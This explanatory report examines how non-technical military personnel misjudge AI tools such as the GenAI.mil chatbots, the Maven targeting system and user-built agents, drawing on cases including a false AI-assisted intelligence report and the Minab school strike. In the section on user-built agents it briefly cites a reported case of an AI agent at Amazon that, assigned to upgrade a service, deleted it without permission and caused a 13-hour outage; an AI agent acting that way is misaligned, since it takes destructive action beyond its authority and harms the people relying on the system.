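# Preventing mistakes by non-technical users of military AI tools

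## Which military AI tools non-specialists use, and how they can misjudge them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many tasks besides operating weapons. Clerks use it to draft letters, logisticians to summarise stock reports, and intelligence staff to search documents and imagery. Commanders approve plans written partly with AI. Most of these people are non-specialist users, meaning that they have no training in how engineers build or test AI systems. This report covers the mistakes they make with these tools and how training, interface design and checking procedures can prevent them.

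In the United States, the Pentagon opened its AI tools to almost everyone at once. On 9 December 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told all personnel to work a new platform, GenAI.mil, into their daily routine (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Many learned of it from a pop-up on their screens. A senior Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) recalled that people in his office wondered whether their computers had been hacked.

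American official terms have changed since then, though the tools have kept their names. The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War, and federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) so became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

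### The general chatbot

GenAI.mil is a web portal for service members, civilian employees and contractors. Users type a question or instruction in ordinary words, attach files if needed, and get a written answer from a large language model. This is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and drafts documents by predicting likely wording. The portal offered Google's Gemini first. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that since 31 August 2026 users can also choose OpenAI's ChatGPT or Grok, and that all three are allowed to handle sensitive unclassified data. Officials plan to put such models on the secret and top-secret networks too, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

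Users mostly describe using AI for paperwork. Soldiers told DefenseScoop they used it for award packages, emails, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures. He drafted an outline and told the model what content he wanted, and its output included points he had not considered. He also warned that users must proofread and check facts. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans received usable text that lacked the terms of military doctrine.

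These users could easily misjudge where an answer comes from. GenAI.mil uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the question, so the answer can only be as good as the collection. An unnamed defence official told DefenseScoop that Gemini on GenAI.mil drew on stored web pages unless the user switched this off, and that the average user would not know to look for the setting. Google pointed to a document on how it curates its index and did not answer detailed questions. The claim therefore rests on one anonymous official speaking days after the launch, and the default may have changed since.

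The Army's chatbot for recruiters draws on a curated set of approved procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In June 2026, GenAI.mil took over a search tool holding more than 50,000 defence policy documents, as CDAO (2026) announced. An answer based on an approved regulation can appear in the same box and the same confident tone as one based on a stray web page, with at most a citation marker to tell them apart.

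Users with access to several models may also put too much trust in agreement between them. Choosing a model by task is sensible, and an official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) prefers Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the three chatbots as a chance to get a "first, second and third opinion". But the models have probably learned from much of the same public text, so all three may repeat the same superseded rule. Checking the current regulation provides stronger evidence than their agreement.

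### The decision-support system

A decision-support system is software that gathers information or recommends an action for a person to accept or reject. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed. It began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage. It now combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, and logistics and supply data, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

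Maven shows users one shared picture of the battlefield in place of many separate programs. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how a commander can ask it for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes a course of action, including the munitions. The commander then clicks on an option to select it.

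Many Maven users never work on targeting. The Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, staff used one Maven tool to pick out diplomatic cables likely to affect access and overflight, and another to summarise the previous 24 hours. The command says the summary took about 15 seconds and replaced four to five hours of staff work (The Vanguard USA, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, 2026), but nobody has independently confirmed the saving.

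A display that combines data from several sources can lead users to assume that everything on it is equally recent and equally certain. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, praised Maven for replacing the "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult. An officer who used eight separate systems worked more slowly, but could notice when two of them gave conflicting information. With a single display, the software may resolve such a conflict before anyone sees it, unless the designers chose to show it.

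Maven also has users outside the United States. NATO's Communications and Information Agency bought a version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. Officers from many countries, each with its own training, can use the same software there.

### The agent that a user builds

An agent is an AI program that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching files or sending messages. Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil in March 2026, and users can build agents with it by describing the task in plain language, without programming (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). The software guides them through the details and assembles the agent. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, agents can take in several data sources, and users can share the agents they build with a team for immediate use.

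Popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) points out that a person should review each draft before submitting it.

Someone who builds an agent may try it on a few familiar cases, like the drafts, and assume it will handle unfamiliar ones. A colleague who receives the agent may know only its name and purpose, and assume somebody tested it. The risk grows when an agent can act as well as write, because its mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them. Breaking Defense recounts a reported case at Amazon in which an agent assigned to upgrade a software service deleted it without asking permission, causing a 13-hour outage. That was a commercial system, and Pentagon officials say their own authorisation sets clear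 limits on what agents may do.

Specialists build some military agents together with the people who will use them. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's generative-AI task force did this with soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, and that the task force's leader says the result cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. A clerk using Agent Designer may have no specialist to help.

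### How many people use them

On 22 September 2026 a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Harper reports that earlier military chatbots had roughly 80,000 users. So more than nine in ten GenAI.mil users had not used an earlier military chatbot, although some had already tried commercial ones.

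Other official figures conflict with these. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026), which is three times Mazol's later estimate of daily users. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than the total Mazol had given days earlier for the platform's whole life. The officials were presumably counting different things. Anyone planning training or support would do well to treat 1.7 million as the number who have tried the platform and half a million as the number who depend on it. The 1.7 million total has hardly changed since early July, when Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave nearly the same figure.

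Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The number will probably rise again, because on 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level, including the reserves. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit.

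The last exact count, from mid-April 2026, was over 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one use of one agent by one person. CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of agents by late June. The April figures average about eleven sessions per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, most of the others must have seen very little use, and people have had few chances to notice their faults.

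### Why a wrong answer reads as well as a right one

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next piece, then adds one of the likelier ones. If a soldier asks for the number of the Army's leave form, "DA Form 31" gets nearly all the probability because it appeared many times in the model's training text. But the paragraph of an obscure supply regulation that covers damaged tents may have appeared rarely or never. If the soldier asks for that paragraph's number, the probability is spread over many numbers that look right, and the model can still pick one and continue in fluent official prose.

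The result is a fabricated output, a fluent and plausible statement by an AI tool that has no basis in its sources. Journalists and engineers often call it a hallucination. The tool produces true and false sentences by the same process, so grammar, tone and layout do not help the reader tell them apart. Careless human writers tend to leave careless prose, but office workers who have learned to look for this sign cannot rely on it with AI drafts. Retrieval lowers the risk by giving the model a real document, but the model can still misread the document, and the document can be out of date.

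An image classifier sorts pictures into fixed categories and gives each category a score, such as 0.62 for "truck" and 0.30 for "bus". The scores can mislead, especially on images unlike those in training, and a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the software is right nine times in ten. But a unit can send everything below a chosen score to a second analyst, and testers can check how often the classifier is right at each score. A chatbot normally shows no such score. If the user asks how sure it is, the model generates its reply in the same way as it generated the answer, so a reply such as "I am confident" also needs checking.

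Maven can give users both kinds of output, because it uses object detection on drone video and also hosts tools that write summaries. Learning to interpret scores does not teach a user how to interpret summaries.

### Too much reliance, too little, and the right amount

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of action, in which the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user misses something because the system did not flag it. A supply clerk makes an error of action by ordering the fuel a tool recommends when the unit's report on the desk shows full tanks. An analyst makes an error of omission by overlooking a vehicle in drone footage because the software drew no box around it.

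Klare uses the term more loosely, for growing reliance on targeting software in general. That blurs a useful distinction, because heavy reliance on a tool that is nearly always right may be sound. Klare also quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, whose worry that human approval of targets could become a formality is closer to the strict meaning.

Satisfaction with a tool is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust. In April, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) that he had used GenAI.mil daily for five months and could not recall ever regretting it. He may have checked everything carefully, but he would also have had no regrets if he had failed to notice its errors.

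Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a user rejects an automated system's advice even though the advice is known to be good. For example, a maintenance planner might see the software make one glaring mistake and go back to her own forecasts of spare parts, even though a year of records shows that the software's forecasts were better than hers.

People sometimes refuse a tool out of reasonable caution rather than aversion. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he would not use GenAI.mil until someone explained how to use it and in which workflows. His caution was reasonable because he had received no training (courses came later) and nobody had shown him that the tool was good at his tasks. The Marine Corps' AI lead said in July 2026 that some Marines "just jump in" while others are very hesitant, MeriTalk reported. Judging whether either response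 is a mistake requires knowing how accurate the tool is at the task.

Calibrated reliance means following a tool's advice as much as its accuracy on the task justifies. A staff officer comes close to this by accepting a chatbot's spelling corrections at a glance but looking up every regulation it cites. Calibrating reliance is hard for non-specialists, who rarely know how accurate the tool is at either task.

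### Which mistakes count

An honest mistake here means one that a person makes while trying to do the job properly and could have avoided with the right knowledge, time or display. Examples include passing on a fabricated citation and giving an AI tool too much information. Tyler Saltsman, a former Army officer who runs a military AI company, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in planning details and internal emails to get a better answer. A user can also create sensitive material by accident. MeriTalk describes a software executive's hypothetical case in which an AI system combines maintenance, supply and deployment data and identifies the units most likely to have readiness problems, an assessment that none of the source documents contained.

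Deliberate misuse is a different problem from misjudging a tool. An officer who has a chatbot invent an inspection report knows that it is false, and better training in how language models work would not stop him. Access controls, audits and discipline deal with such cases. But intent can be hard to establish. Some personnel used public chatbots for official paperwork before GenAI.mil existed, and a clerk who did so might have knowingly broken a rule or might never have heard of it.

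Users cannot detect some other faults. If a supplier's update makes a model worse at reading tables, or a data feed silently drops half its records, the user may see no sign of it, so the people who test and maintain the system are responsible for finding the fault. Which faults users can detect depends partly on design. For example, outdated intelligence maps, which a preliminary US assessment linked to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, look current if the screen shows only the location. If the screen also shows when someone last verified the entry, a careful user has a chance to catch the error.

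## How a user's mistake turns into a military error

A wrong answer on a user's screen does little harm by itself. It becomes a military error when the user passes it on and somebody with authority acts on it. Other people usually have a chance to stop it before then, and an investigation has to establish why they did or didn't stop it.

### Five points at which to look

An investigator can trace an error through five points: the data the tool holds, the question the user asks, the answer the tool gives, the sharing of that answer with others, and the decision someone bases on it.

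Suppose a clerk has to plan a route for a convoy of 40-tonne fuel trucks. The unit's chatbot searches a folder of engineers' reports, where the newest survey of the northern bridge predates a flood. The clerk types "Confirm that the northern route can take our trucks" instead of asking what limits apply. The chatbot replies that the bridge can carry 50 tonnes, without giving the date of the survey. The clerk copies the figure into the convoy order, next to figures that engineers checked last week. The commander reads a complete, tidy order and signs it.

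Each person knows less about where the number came from than the one before, though nobody behaves recklessly. The clerk could have opened the survey and seen its date, but the commander sees only the number and may not know that a chatbot supplied it. An investigator therefore has to trace the number back to records the commander never saw.

| Point | What to establish | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
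| Data | What the tool held on the subject, how old it was, and what relevant information sat elsewhere | Database entries and their dates |
| Question | The user's exact words and any attached files | The log of prompts |
| Answer | What the tool returned, with any sources and warnings | The saved output |
| Passage | Who forwarded the answer, in what form, and what dropped out | Successive versions of the report |
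| Decision | What the decision-maker saw, what else he or she checked, and how long that took | Orders, display recordings and interviews |

At each point the investigator also asks what should have stopped the error. The safeguard may have been missing, for example because no rule required the clerk to look up the survey's date. It may have failed, for example because an engineer reviewed the order but missed the old figure. Or it may have worked, perhaps late. Someone has to set up a missing safeguard, while one that failed may need a better design, more time or better-trained people. If the evidence doesn't show what happened to the safeguard, the investigator should record the point as unknown.

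### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were reportedly in the air, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, which relays CNN's reporting. Officials then examined the intelligence more closely and found that an analyst had produced the report with AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

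An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The reporting came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The accounts do not include the wording of the analyst's question, so an outsider cannot tell whether it already suggested a nuclear cargo.

The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. It is unclear whether the model fabricated the claim or misread a real entry, since a manifest can list pumps or metals that have both civil and nuclear uses. A saved copy of the answer and the passages it drew on would show which happened.

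The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This probably made the error much harder to notice, because readers of such a report expect that an analyst has weighed the sources, and the format gives them little reason to suspect that a chatbot did it instead. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay's argument that an AI-assisted assessment can gain the authority of vetted intelligence as it moves up a chain of command.

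Officials caught the error only when they looked more closely before the boarding, with aircraft already in the air. The accounts do not identify these officials or explain what made them look again. Any earlier check between the analyst and the wider military either did not exist or failed. Several officials told CNN that no single set of standards exists for verifying what these tools produce, and that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules. A second analyst might have caught the error with an hour's work by comparing the report with the manifest before the report's release (a later section covers such independent checks).

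The account depends on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's judgment.

It is also not known whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference matters for prevention, although a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* dismissed it, calling the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If the analyst put secret intelligence into a public chatbot, the command has a problem with access and handling rules. If the tool was an approved one with access to secret data, users could make the same mistake again while following every rule.

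CNN's sources also said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said AI was adding to the pressure for speed. Nobody appears to have tested these impressions. A commander who responded by training only junior staff would be relying on weak evidence and would leave out the senior people who accepted the finished report.

### The school at Minab

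On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation later told Bloomberg that it had found an accumulation of smaller decisions and several missed chances to prevent the strike (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

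The error began with outdated data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main database, so the correction did not reach the people who chose targets.

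The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to explain, because the commercial pictures show that the walls and the pitch already existed in about 2019, seven years before the strike. The military image may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the changes without anyone recognising a school. A new picture would have solved the first problem, but the second would have required a trained person with enough time to study the image.

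Planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's naval division was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. As far as the published account shows, Maven was helping to rank sites that its users already took to be military. Such a ranking could be sensible even if the users were wrong that Minab was still a military site.

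Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though investigators could not say why. This is automation bias in the form of an omission, in which users miss a problem because the system doesn't flag it. The absence of a warning is informative only if the system checks for the problem. According to one person familiar with the work, Maven's maker, Palantir, added functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The person said these functions had already caught some anomalies. Their addition suggests that Maven had no equivalent check in February. The section on interface design also covers warnings about the age of data.

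A proposed target then passes through what the military calls the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. These steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders. The Minab site passed whatever reviews it received, but Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm did not review it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of the Pentagon's specialist teams for this work by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials blamed the missed review on both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. The review had become routine but was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

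#### People, data or software

Several people close to the government or the supplier blame the information and those responsible for it. A source close to the White House, quoted in The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*, attributed the strike to "bad intel; old maps". Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to expect more from a tool than the contract promises.

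Critics focus on the pace of the process. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who has written about military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that AI had greatly shortened the time from identifying a target to destroying it, and that strikes on Iran at that speed and scale would have been impossible or nearly so without it. He was speaking in early March about the whole campaign, so his remarks are not evidence about this one target. The investigation's account supports part of his argument. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare target lists, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

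The two explanations are compatible. People left an error in the database, and a fast process gave others little opportunity to notice it. The explanations differ over what a slower process would have achieved. Staff who compile a list by hand may open a recent image of each site, or they may copy the same false label from the database. Faster list-making also does not force anyone to hurry the later reviews, because planners can spend the saved hours on verification. The officials attributed the shortened time for finalising targets to the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack.

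United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They held that the United States was reckless, not merely negligent, in failing to update and verify the target information, because it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The Pentagon officials described many small failures, which would be closer to an honest mistake. Deciding between the two accounts would require knowing what the people who approved the target had been told.

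The Pentagon has not published that information. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, although officials had said for months that it was nearly complete. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

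Until the report appears, the false database entry and the missing civilian-harm review are the best-supported claims, because officials gave specific details of both. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven has weaker support, because it comes from unnamed officials and nobody has published the screens, logs or messages that would show what staff looked at. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned, or that the strike would not have happened without it.

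### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

Official inquiries have published findings on two older cases. Both involved trained crews operating automated air-defence systems, not desk clerks or language models. Patriot crews acted on a wrong classification, while the crew of the USS Vincennes acted against correct data.

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software compares the speed, height and path of each object on the radar with stored threat profiles, then shows the crew a classification. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, missiles from another unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

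The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The board considered the profile Patriot used to recognise such missiles too broad, because it reflected missiles from around the world rather than the specific threat from Iraq. Patriot also received no reply from the radio system that identifies an aircraft as friendly, and the board thought the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The crew believed that a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

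In the five-point trace, the stored profile was faulty data and the classification was a wrong answer. The friendly-identification system failed, and the crew had no good link to other radars and commanders, who might have recognised the Tornado. The crew's own judgment was the last safeguard, and it failed too, although they had little information to contradict the classification. The board found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with too little on spotting false alarms.

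The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's wartime performance in January 2005 and found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. Such a design suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. But the panel counted only nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot had to engage, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had misclassified just one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Roughly one alarm in three would have been false, even though a crew could know that the software was right about almost every aircraft.

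On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and using Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks and other information.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official US investigation. The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft had been climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain it was descending and gathering speed. Early on, an operator had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the operator's equipment might still have been directed at the airfield, where it could pick up a signal from another aircraft. Once the crew expected a fighter, some of them reported the behavior they expected from one. Fogarty called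 this "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit a story they already believe.

Aegis's data and main answer were therefore right, and people introduced the error when they read the answer and passed it on. In the middle of a gun battle, with only minutes to act, the captain received false spoken reports from a crew he had reason to trust. Several safeguards failed. The aircraft did not reply to radio warnings, and a crew member's suggestion that it might be a commercial flight did not change the outcome.

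The displays made it hard to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway pointed to another possible cause. The system had given the airliner a new track number and the old number had passed to a distant aircraft, so anyone who called up the old number would have seen correct figures for the wrong plane.

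The crew thought they were reporting what the system showed. They did not reject advice they knew to be good, so this was not algorithm aversion. Telling them to trust the computer more would have helped only if they had first read it correctly. If the Patriot crews had been told to trust their computer less, they would have had a minute to decide and almost no other information to use.

### The leading question

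The Vincennes crew looked for signs of a fighter and found them. A user of a search tool or chatbot can do the same with a one-sentence request. In a hypothetical attributed to Andrew Moore, a former AI adviser to US Central Command, someone asks an AI tool for evidence that a suspicion is true and gets 15,000 supporting items. The user may then feel that the matter is settled.

The roughly 15,000 items are weak evidence against the ship, because the user asked only for support. A large enough store of intercepts, shipping records and news reports will show many innocent ships calling at a suspicious port or sharing an owner with a sanctioned firm. The user could test the result by asking the same question about an ordinary ship of similar size on a similar route. If the tool also finds about 15,000 items for that ship, the original result gives no reason for suspicion. Language models add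 another problem, because they continue from the words they receive. A model asked to explain why a cargo is nuclear-related is likely to produce an explanation, even if the cargo is fertiliser.

Many of the reports a tool finds may come from a single source, a problem intelligence analysts call circular reporting. For example, an informant tells an intelligence officer that a ship is carrying weapons parts. The officer files a report, three agencies summarise it, and dozens of briefings repeat the summaries. The tool finds all of these documents, but if the informant lied, they are all wrong.

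A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, and new evidence multiplies them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. Suppose one ship in a hundred like this one carries weapons parts, so the odds start at 1 to 99, and an informant's report is five times as likely if the ship carries them as if it doesn't. One report raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Reports from three informants who have had no contact with each other multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, which raises them to 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%. But if the later reports merely copy the first, the probability stays at about 5%,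 even with 15,000 copies.

Press coverage of the Chinese ship shows the same pattern. Outlook India, Hindustan Times, Ynet (*AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, 2026) and Israel National News (*AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, 2026) all relayed CNN's report. The four articles therefore rely on one investigation, and if CNN's sources were mistaken, all four repeat the mistake.

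AI tools can create this kind of false agreement themselves. The essay summarised by HeadTopics warns that the CIA, the State Department and the armed services will probably use the same underlying models and overlapping data. Their assessments could then agree because they share an origin, as with the three chatbots on GenAI.mil.

A user can avoid part of the problem by asking "What is this ship carrying, and how do we know?" instead of "Find evidence that this ship is carrying nuclear parts," because the more open question leaves room for an innocent answer. The user can also ask for evidence against the suspicion and for the original source of each supporting item. The tool's answers may still be wrong, so someone has to read at least the main original sources, which is practical when 15,000 items trace back to two intercepts and a newspaper article.

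## Measuring whether users rely on a tool too much or too little

Measuring whether users rely on an AI tool too much or too little means recording what they do when the tool is right and when it is wrong. Usage and opinion are not enough, because staff who like the tool and use it every day may trust it too much, and staff who avoid it may have good reason to. Researchers have run experiments on this with officer cadets, pilots and other military personnel, mostly on targeting tasks. A unit can run a smaller test on its own work.

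### Four outcomes and two rates

A tool's advice is either right or wrong, and the user either follows it or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Too little reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Too much reliance | Correct rejection |

Even sensible reliance on a good tool will sometimes lead to an error, so one bad outcome does not prove that a user relies on it too much or too little. Measuring automation bias (too much reliance) and algorithm aversion (too little) takes many cases and two rates: the share of wrong advice that users follow, and the share of right advice that they reject.

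Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user who rejects 4 of the right ones and follows 5 of the wrong ones has rejected 5% of the right advice and followed 25% of the wrong advice. Dividing the 5 wrong recommendations she followed by all 100 gives only 5%, which makes her look far more careful than she is. If the tool improved until only 2 recommendations in 100 were wrong, this figure would fall to 2% even if she stopped checking and followed both.

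It also helps to know what the user thought before seeing the advice. If a clerk has already worked out that a bridge can carry 50 tonnes and the tool gives the same figure, her agreement is not evidence that she relied on the tool.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the most direct military test, reported in *What is Human in Judgment*. In May 2025 they gave an aircraft-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

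Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback after each one. They then identified ten test aircraft, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden. After participants gave an initial answer, a supposed team member usually offered an identification, and they could keep or change their answer. The instructions described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

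The main analysis covers AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). But these totals include trials in which the advice was right, so following it could not have led to a wrong answer.

Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The 95% confidence intervals, ranges calculated so that about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value, were 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. The estimated rates are about twice those across all trials because about half the advice was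 wrong. Cadets did better by either measure, but a commander who wants to know how often users follow wrong advice when they receive it needs the rate for wrong-advice trials alone, about 8% for cadets rather than 4%.

#### The doubtful figure for aversion

In the same analysis, cadets rejected good advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people in both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but the numbers probably do not support this.

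According to the paper, the count covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the total of 516 seems to include nearly all trials with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier aircraft each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 such trials. The AI should have contradicted the cadet in only about half of them, or roughly 260, because only two answers were possible and the advice was right or wrong at random.

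The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so its count of rejections seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

About 258 of the 516 trials should have had right advice, and the paper counts 229 rejections, or nearly nine in ten. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. If their first answers in the test were equally good, the AI agreed with them in about 199 of those 258 trials, and only about 30 of the 229 rejections were real refusals. This is a rough estimate, and the true number may well be higher because the test images were harder than the practice ones. The 44% is not usable as a measure of algorithm aversion until someone recounts the trials by first answer.

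The same coding probably makes the 8% and 18% too low. A participant whose first answer was wrong and matched the wrong advice had nothing to switch to, and so was counted as resisting it. This would affect the civilians more, because they got only 52% of the practice aircraft right. The real gap between the groups may be wider than the published one.

#### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that their study design cannot prove it. As evidence, they point out that cadets paid attention to how well tested an adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The civilians changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both conditions, 11.7% and 11.4% respectively.

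In this experiment, participants could learn nothing useful from the description of one adviser as "tested", because that adviser was right no more often than the other. There were two possible answers and half the advice was wrong, so following either adviser was no better than guessing, and a participant who knew this would have ignored them both. Asking how well someone has tested a tool is still a good habit.

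The study did not randomly assign people to West Point or its courses, so other differences between the cadets and the civilians could explain the result. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, and people who know the answer need advice less. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft measure skill only crudely. Participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict their errors in the model, which weakens the case that education about AI protected the cadets. The civilians also answered three years earlier, before chatbots came into wide use. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, for a small amount of course credit.

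The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which a user misses something because the tool fails to mention it. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving explicit advice. Staff in the Minab case who expected Maven to flag old data were relying on the tool to alert them to a problem. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong labels might still overlook an aircraft that the software never labels.

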